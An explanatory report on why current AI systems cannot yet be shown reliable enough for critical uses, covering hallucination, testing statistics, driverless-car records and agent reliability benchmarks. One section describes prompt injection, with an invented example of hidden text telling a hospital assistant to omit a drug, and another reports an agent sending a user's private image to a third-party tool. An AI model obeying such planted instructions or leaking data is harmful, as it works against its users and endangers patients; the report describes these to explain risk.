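# Why training methods and tools do not yet make AI systems reliable enough for critical uses

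## What reliability means and how current AI systems fail

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does what its developers and users intend, under stated conditions and over a stated amount of use. Reliability matters most in critical uses, where one failure can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or large irreversible damage. Most systems that organisations now consider for such work are general-purpose, meaning that the same underlying software can draft a letter, write a computer program or summarise a patient's record. These systems fail less often than they used to, but they still hallucinate, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, and they make other mistakes that are hard to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest international review of the evidence, with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that no known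 combination of methods makes general-purpose AI reliable enough for critical uses (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### From a body of text to an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and puts out text. Its behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called parameters, which no programmer sets by hand. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "take one tablet", for instance, "daily" should get a high probability and "purple" a tiny one. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. Repeating this across the whole collection produces a model with a command of grammar, style and many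 facts.

A computer produces an answer by picking one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

This first stage favors true sentences over merely plausible ones only to the extent that true sentences are more common in the training text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, describes the result as an asymmetry. Models learn to turn a sentence into many related forms, and keeping those forms fluent is easier than keeping them factual.

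Post-training follows a model's initial training and turns a text predictor into something people can use. The model learns from examples of good answers, from ratings, or from rewards for correct results. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines as using people's evaluations or preferences as the reward signal. Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from post-training and from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer.

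A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a hospital's database. The model generates a request in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the program, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. If the software repeats this process, with each result shaping the next request, the model becomes the core of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent makes a mistake than when a chatbot does, because an agent can send an email or change a record itself, while a chatbot only shows text for somebody to act on.

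Reliability is therefore a property of the whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and any checks around it. Two hospitals using the same model could have quite different failure rates.

### Reliability is not capability

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure capability, which is what a system can do at its best or on average. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two versions of an AI assistant that writes the list of medicines a patient takes home. Version A handles all patients, including those with failing kidneys whose doses need adjusting, and gets 99% of its lists entirely right. Version B cannot adjust doses for kidney disease and passes a quarter of the patients to a pharmacist, but 99.9% of the lists it writes are right.

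A benchmark that counts correct lists would put A far ahead, at 99% against about 75%. But if 200 patients go home each day, A produces two wrong lists daily, while B writes 150 lists a day and gets about one wrong a week. A is more capable, but B is more reliable on the lists it writes. Whether even B is reliable enough depends on the failure rate the hospital can tolerate. Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. The hospital could infer very little from B's record on adult wards about how it would perform with children, whose doses follow different rules.

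The same gap appears in descriptions of real systems. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), published with the 2026 review, said that leading systems could complete some software tasks that take a human programmer multiple hours. In the review itself, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Both statements describe 2025, and the task lengths have grown since. They are compatible because systems sometimes complete longer tasks than users can count on them to complete.

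### What the International AI Safety Report found

In section 2.2.1 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025. Many kinds of failure, including hallucination, have become less likely, though mistakes remain common on more complex tasks. New training methods and access to tools can make failures rarer still, but they usually do not eliminate them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains".

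A method might cut failures tenfold and still not ensure reliability, because too many failures remain or because nobody can show that few enough remain. Bengio and colleagues, who consider both problems, note that even a model's developers often cannot explain its behaviour, predict the particular ways it will fail, or show that it will not fail in those ways. There are few systematic evaluations of how reliable agents are, and they follow no common standard. Some failures, such as reliance on outdated information, may be discovered only once people are using the system.

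The finding also has limits. It concerns methods available at the start of 2026. In their longer discussion, Bengio and colleagues write that none can "yet" ensure high reliability, which leaves open what later methods might do. They do not claim that people do better, and they acknowledge that human professionals make mistakes too. Section 2.2.1 also does not define "high reliability" numerically. This makes the conclusion difficult to test, because a system that is reliable enough for one critical use may be far too unreliable for another.

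In the January 2025 edition, Bengio reported that there was no fail-proof method against hallucination and no robust evidence that the proposed methods worked. The 2026 edition gives a more positive account of what the methods achieve but states just as firmly that they offer no guarantees.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* received two interim updates, and the *Second key update* (2025) appeared in November of that year. The 2026 edition appears to have had no update by early October 2026. The closest equivalent is the *Preliminary Report* that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released on 1 July 2026. The panel will follow it with an annual report for a meeting in May 2027. It still lists reliability, factual output and complex multi-step projects among the limitations of current AI, so the published assessment has not changed in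 substance. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and also co-chairs the panel, and two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition.

### The kinds of failure

Bengio and colleagues present a table of documented failures, sorted by kind. It lists cases without rates, and several of them had already appeared in the 2025 edition and so involve older models. The table therefore shows what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often these failures happen now.

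Hallucination is the best-known failure. Lawyers have submitted briefs that cite nonexistent court decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and Bengio recounts that some lawyers adopted the technology because they trusted that result. The model did substantially worse under different test settings or when compared with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt, and lawyers who used it without adequate oversight faced professional consequences for its errors. Even a sound exam score would not have protected them, because a candidate can pass with a fair number of wrong answers, while one invented precedent can discredit a whole brief.

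In results up to November 2025, successive AI models improved on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Yet Bengio and colleagues observe that even the leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. They also note that leading models pass medical exams, but in one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions posed.

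Basic reasoning errors are more surprising, because AI systems can also solve some very hard problems. Documented errors include failures to carry out mathematical calculations and to infer simple causal relationships. Yet in 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Bengio and colleagues call such performance "jagged", and note that systems still struggle to count the objects in an image and to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. An examiner can safely assume that a student who solves an olympiad problem can count, but that assumption does not hold for AI systems. A tester who tries only hard cases may therefore miss failures on easy ones.

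A third kind of failure, called out-of-distribution failure, occurs when the input differs from the model's training data. In a documented example, image recognition systems misclassify a picture when the background lighting or context changes, even though the object is the same. Bengio gives a hypothetical example in which a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi would not work as expected if its training data came from mothers in urban Canada. Good test results in urban Canada would not reveal the problem.

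Agents can also fail in how they use tools. In one documented case, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool. Such failures can happen even when every tool works correctly, because the agent may call the wrong tool or share something it should have withheld. Bengio and colleagues also record failures of short-term working memory, in which the system loses track of information it needs for the task.

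When several agents work together, an error can pass from one to the next. Bengio and colleagues describe a system for reviewing research literature in which a lead agent assigns parts of the question to subordinate agents. If a subordinate reports a result that is not in its source, the lead agent may build the final answer on it. Agents that run on the same underlying model may also fail on the same cases, which makes one a poor check on another. There is less evidence for this kind of failure than for the others, and Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. The documented case in the table is a related problem, in which a group of agents failed to manage a shared resource because their individual incentives conflicted with the collective good.

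Any of these failures could strike the invented hospital assistant.

| Kind of failure | How it might appear in a medication list |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The list includes a blood thinner that no doctor prescribed. |
| Basic reasoning error | The assistant finds the right weight and the right dose per kilogram, then multiplies them wrongly. |
| Unfamiliar input | A letter from a foreign hospital uses a local brand name, and the assistant takes it for a different drug. |
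| Wrong use of a tool | The assistant opens the record of another patient with the same surname. |
| Error passed between agents | One agent reports a discontinued drug as current, and a second agent copies it into the list. |

### Why confident errors escape notice

When a conventional program encounters a missing value, it often stops and displays an error message, so staff know that something has failed and roughly where to look. Every failure in the table above instead produces a complete, tidy list of medicines. The wrong line has the same grammar and layout as the right ones, so a pharmacist can find it only by comparing each entry with the patient's records, which takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

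Ordinary software makes silent errors too, but a programmer who learns of one can usually reproduce it by entering the same data again, then find the cause and fix it. A language model may answer correctly the second time, and even when the error recurs, there is rarely a single faulty line of code to correct.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that users often treat confident language as evidence that a statement is reliable. Confidence and detail are some evidence of knowledge when a person speaks, but a language model can produce the same tone whether or not its facts are right. Professionals can be misled too. Bengio cites a 2022 study in which programmers who used AI wrote code with more security vulnerabilities without realizing it, though models have improved substantially since then.

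### Accidents and attacks

All these failures can happen by accident. An attacker can also cause a system to fail, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate subject. Their main example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, and the agent then follows them against its user's wishes. For example, someone could add white text on a white background to a referral letter, instructing the hospital assistant to leave out a drug. Such attacks are especially hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

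Adversarial training, which exposes a model to difficult inputs so that it learns to respond well to them, can help against both accidents and attacks. However, the rate of accidental failures does not predict how often a system will fail under attack. Testers can estimate that rate from a sample of the cases the system ordinarily meets, whereas an attacker searches for one input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly. If Version B gets 999 lists in 1,000 right on an ordinary ward, that figure applies only while nobody is trying to make it fail.

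## Setting the failure rate a critical use allows, and the testing needed to show it

Whether 999 correct lists in 1,000 are enough depends on how a wrong list would affect a patient and how many lists the hospital issues. Safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm, how severe each kind of harm would be and how often it would occur. The operator or a regulator then decides what frequency of each to tolerate, setting lower limits for more severe harms.

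The pressure in a chemical tank might rise to a dangerous level about once in ten years. If the operator will accept an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years, the automatic relief system may fail on at most one in 2,000 of the occasions when it has to act. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that engineers set the requirement for a computer in the same way. They first analyse the whole plant or aircraft, then derive the requirement from how often a computer failure would lead to an accident.

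The right unit for a failure rate depends on how the system is used. A rate per hour suits a computer that controls a dangerous process continuously, while a probability of failure on demand suits an emergency shutdown system that seldom acts. For flight controls, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

### The targets in aviation and in IEC 61508

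The best-known target comes from civil aviation, which allows no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the US Federal Aviation Administration's target. Even a rate this low adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many safety-critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

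Littlewood and Strigini also point out that the aviation figure excluded software faults. DO-178B, the industry's software guidance, instead prescribed how developers should build and check a program. Twenty years after submitting their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* how they had paraphrased this position: a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, and so regulators will certify by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature.

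IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level is a target range for the rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Functions that act on demand | Functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
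| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The middle column applies to functions that are needed no more than once a year. The tank's relief system, with its limit of one failure in 2,000 demands, would need SIL 3. Secondary accounts of the bands differ, so the standard itself is the better source. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, summarise SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. That is the strict end of the on-demand band, and a system that fails almost ten times as often can still meet SIL 4.

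The standard also recommends development practices for each level, with more demanding practices at higher levels. Following them does not show that a system has reached the failure rate set for its level. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still could not agree on what failure rate anyone may claim on the basis of following a level's practices.

### When human performance is the right yardstick

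Many people would instead require the machine to do better than the person it replaces. This works well when both face the same cases and their mistakes have the same consequences. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating in situations where a surgeon could not.

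A comparison with people can also show that a fixed target is too strict to be useful. Suppose doctors' medication lists lead to 40 harmful errors a year, and the hospital allows a machine at most 10. An AI assistant that caused 20 would exceed that limit but halve the number of harmful errors. Rejecting it would leave patients worse off unless the hospital had a better way to improve the lists.

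Human performance is a less useful standard when a machine can fail in ways that people do not. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, and their colleagues have learned to look out for the common ones, whereas a single model can make the same unfamiliar mistake with the same drug on every ward in one morning. For some functions, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor within seconds, human performance may be too poor to serve as a standard. Even where people do the job, the standard depends on which people are chosen. The average for drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a car that beats it could still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

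### A target for the hospital

In the hospital example, which is entirely invented, the assistant writes 1,000,000 medication lists a year for a large group of hospitals, treated here as one. The hospital tolerates 10 harmful undetected errors a year, or 1 in 100,000 lists. A harmful undetected error is a mistake that could injure the patient and that nobody corrects before the patient acts on the list. Version B, which got 99.9% of its lists right, would produce about 1,000 wrong lists a year. All but 10 of those would have to be harmless or be corrected in time.

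To judge a failure rate, one needs to know its unit and the harm each failure can do. The hospital's assistant works continuously, and ten errors a year is one about every 900 hours, over a hundred times as often as SIL 1 permits in continuous use. The target of 1 in 100,000 is therefore not SIL 4, even though the table lists that number there. The hospital can consider such a rate because one wrong list usually endangers one patient, whereas a failed reactor shutdown could endanger a city.

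### The rule of three

To calculate how many lists the hospital must test to show that the assistant meets its target, assume that each list has the same probability p of containing a harmful undetected error, and that an error in one list doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that one list has no such errors is 1 − p, so the chance that n lists all have none is (1 − p)^n.

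Now suppose that n lists have gone by without a failure. The largest p that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. So if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

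The hospital wants that bound to be 1 in 100,000, so it needs about 300,000 lists, nearly four months of output, with no harmful undetected errors.

A good system will often fail this test. An assistant that is twice as good as the target, with one harmful error in 200,000 lists, would make an average of 1.5 errors in 300,000 lists. Its chance of making none, and so passing, is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. An assistant ten times as good as the target would pass 74% of the time, and one would have to be nearly 60 times as good to pass 95% of the time. The hospital could instead allow up to 12 errors in a longer test. The assistant that is twice as good would then pass about four times in five, but the test would take some 1.9 million lists, almost two years of output.

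If the developer corrects the fault after a failed test and tries again, the count restarts from zero, because the corrected assistant is a different system. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. An assistant whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 passes the test 5% of the time by luck, so a developer who submits 14 slightly altered versions with this same failure rate has a better than even chance that at least one will pass.

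The calculation also assumes that the lists in the test are typical of those the hospital will need, that the trials are independent, and that reviewers notice every harmful error. These conditions are hard to meet. If a confusing template on one ward causes batches of ten lists to succeed or fail together, 300,000 lists provide only as much evidence as 30,000 independent trials. If reviewers notice half of the harmful errors, the hospital needs 600,000 lists with no harmful errors found to support the same claim. Reviewing 300,000 lists at five minutes each takes 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 pharmacists.

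### Where testing runs out

The hospital's test is expensive, but a large organisation could do it. Under the same rule, the aviation target requires three billion hours of flight without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need over 340,000 years to complete them, and a thousand aircraft would need more than three centuries.

Engineers have known this for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this requirement ran at once, the first failure would be expected after 114 years. The calculation considers only the program's inputs and outputs, so it applies to a language model as much as to flight software.

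Predicting reliability from debugging data does not remove the need for impractically long testing. Engineers test a program until it fails, correct the fault and test again. They then fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the results and use it to predict how reliable the program will be after further corrections. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. By extending the curve, they predicted that the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would alone take about 340,000 years.

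Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units, and total test time was 22 times that estimate. By the 130th failure, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but total test time was 70 times the estimate. The returns diminish because testers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves many faults that each occur very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

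They also warn that most reliability growth models assume every correction works, although a bad one can introduce a new fault of any size. This objection seems more serious for language models than for ordinary software, because training a model to correct one mistake changes parameters it uses for many other tasks.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how likely a system is to keep running without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion about the system, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure, after a clean run of t₀, is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand. By the same formula, 300,000 clean lists would give the hospital only about a 23% chance that the next million contain no harmful error. This is consistent with meeting the hospital's target, which allows ten harmful errors in a million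 lists.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level, but elsewhere accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the reliability requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they find neither option "very appealing".

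The limit these results put on what testing can show varies from system to system. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that other writers credited them with a universal limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had meant that each kind of evidence reaches a limit that depends on the system and on how much testing someone is prepared to pay for. On that view, the hospital's target is within reach and the aviation target is far beyond it.

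### Evidence besides a long test

Prior evidence can shorten the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's full formula, it acts much like extra hours of failure-free operation. If the assistant had already written 200,000 lists without a failure in another hospital with the same patients, drugs and software, 100,000 more might be enough. But no two hospitals are quite the same, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for deciding how much to discount the earlier record.

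A developer's past success is limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. If all ten systems built with a method were sufficiently reliable, and there is no other information, their formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fall short. In another of their examples, engineers want to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that they must be nearly convinced of the million hours before it begins.

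Expert judgement can supply a belief of this kind, but only if the expert is extraordinarily sure. Say an expert is 99% certain that the assistant fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 lists. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that it fails on every list. The chance of a failure on the next list is then about 1 in 100, a thousand times the target. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that expert judgement will remain part of such safety cases because some uncertainty is inevitable, and they look for a rigorous way to draw cautious claims from that judgement.

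Design can reduce the amount of evidence that testing must provide. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture leads to a formula that any engineer can work out. A complicated system does the main job, and a much simpler system beside it can also prevent an accident. The simple system may be small enough to have no faults. The probability that both fail on the same occasion is no greater than the complicated system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000, and engineers can establish this without measuring such a small number directly.

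This argument is strong for a reactor, where a simple circuit can shut everything down, but weaker for a medication list. A short program can block any dose above a fixed maximum, but it has no simple rule for detecting that a doctor meant to stop a drug last week. Mathematical proof has a similar limitation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world.

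The third reply is to test faster. Butler and Finelli made an exception to their pessimism for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme requirement needs only 1.3 years of testing. This doesn't help with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. The hospital assistant is closer to the slow system, because many copies working through old patient records at once could write 300,000 lists very quickly.

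Someone must still decide whether the lists are right. Butler and Finelli observed that this checking often takes longer than running the program. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now about the simulation and the method of telling right answers from wrong ones.

Testers can also concentrate on difficult conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists ways to do this for AI: giving the system more tasks in less time, putting deliberate errors in its inputs, and making its environment harsher, for instance by making tools fail. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but to turn their results into a failure rate, testers must know how often the difficult conditions arise in ordinary use. If the assistant makes a harmful error in 1 in 100 lists for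 patients on chemotherapy, and those patients receive 1 in 1,000 of all lists, errors in this group alone affect 1 in 100,000 of all lists, which is the hospital's entire allowance.

Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure and a stated range of operating conditions as well as evidence, and that the evidence no longer supports the claim when the conditions change materially. All of these have been disputed in the case of driverless cars.

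### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with a public record of both their failures and how much they are used. Before that record existed, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to establish that such cars were safe. Their benchmark was the American death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

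Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has nearly covered the first of those distances. Its latest analysis includes 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, than human drivers would have over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

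The first percentage is based on far more crashes than the second. The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives 55 fewer serious ones. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars against about 1,025 for human drivers, and about three serious crashes against 58. Three crashes are so few that, from chance alone, the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Any reduction in that range would be a large improvement on human driving, if the human figure is right.

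Waymo's record provides much less evidence about deaths. Clubic reports that the company has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its 271 million miles also combine several years, five cities and successive versions of the software, so they do not quite fit the rule of three, which assumes a single test. At the latest quarter's pace of about 50 million miles, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

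Waymo produced these comparisons itself, including the estimate of how human drivers would have done. It based that estimate on police reports and local mileage, then applied a 32% correction to injury crashes because drivers do not report all of them. The correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be around three-quarters. Waymo says the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted its earlier paper, which compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles.

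An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, also covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to the company's own figure. Results varied widely between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

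The IIHS analysis is independent, but it depends on driverless mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies need not publish theirs. The researchers also had to decide which crashes to count, because a federal rule requires driverless car companies to report any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, including minor contacts that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. The 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, which Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions, therefore do not contradict the favourable comparisons.

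Infobae reports that critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors and automatic emergency braking, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that replacing typical city driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, but much weaker evidence that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that company-wide totals can divert attention from unusual cases.

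Waymo's system is also narrow. It only drives, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company's figures cover only driving on urban roads it had mapped in advance. Nobody can infer from those figures how often a general-purpose model will get a medication list wrong, or even how well the same cars drive on other kinds of road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars had entered active construction zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide and filed two recalls. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had caused no collision or injury. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer, briefly hidden from the car, was directing traffic by hand. Waymo had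 already recalled its cars earlier in the year for entering freeway construction zones, and had resumed the service that summer.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail badly in rare situations, so recalls are compatible with the crash statistics. But they show how hard it is to know that a correction has worked. In 2025 Waymo updated its whole fleet's software because its cars were driving past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the incidents happened after the update.

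## Measuring whether a system succeeds every time

A crash rate or a percentage of correct lists is an average, so it does not show how failures are spread across cases. Suppose two versions of the hospital assistant each write correct lists for 90% of test patients. The steady version succeeds with the same 90% of patients on every run and always fails with the rest. The erratic version has a 90% chance of success with each patient on every run. Testers who run each case only once cannot tell the two versions apart.

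Running each case eight times can distinguish an erratic version of a system from a steady one when both are right 90% of the time. The erratic version fails at random, so its chance of getting a given patient's list right all eight times is 0.9^8, or 43%. The steady version always fails on the same patients, so it still gets the list right every time for 90% of them. Testers call this measure pass^k, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all of k attempts. Pass@k is much more lenient, because it counts a task if any of the k attempts succeeds. On pass@8 the erratic version scores almost 100% and the steady one 90%, so the erratic version ranks higher. Pass@k makes sense when a quick check can pick out the good attempt, as when a program has to pass a set of tests.

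Each patient receives only one list, so both versions would send the same number of patients home with a wrong one. But the hospital can do more about the steady version's errors. If, for example, they all involve patients on two blood thinners, a pharmacist can write the lists for those patients and the rest will be right. The erratic version has no such group to exclude. Comparing two runs can expose its errors, though, because they often disappear on the second run. This check would miss the steady version's errors, which it repeats on the second run.

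Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. For an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, this gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* describes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs of one task are too few to support that claim. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula is right on average over many tasks, but its estimate for any single task is very noisy.

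### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to measure such differences. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves across repeated runs under the same conditions, and robustness is how well it keeps performing when conditions change. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

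They split these dimensions into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. For outcome consistency, they find the share p of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, and then average this quantity over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

A task that the system always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. The steady hospital assistant scores 1, and the erratic one scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. With few runs, chance raises the score on average. Over five runs per task, the erratic assistant would average about 0.71, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

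Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the validation set of GAIA, which has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. The other was the airline part of τ-bench (tau-bench), in which the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings. The agent succeeds if the final database matches the expected one. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

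Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls at a rate of 0.2, and changed data formats, such as writing a departure time of "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for rule violations and judged how serious they were.

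Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists the current scores. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest score among the 15 agents, with each agent's score averaged over both benchmarks.

| Dimension | Measure | How the researchers calculate it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
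| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Share kept when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Rewording | Share kept when the request is paraphrased | 0.76–0.96 |
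| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success got higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus average severity, counting only tasks with a broken rule | 0.39–0.88 |

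### What the 15 agents did

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They conclude that 24 months of development brought only small improvements in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

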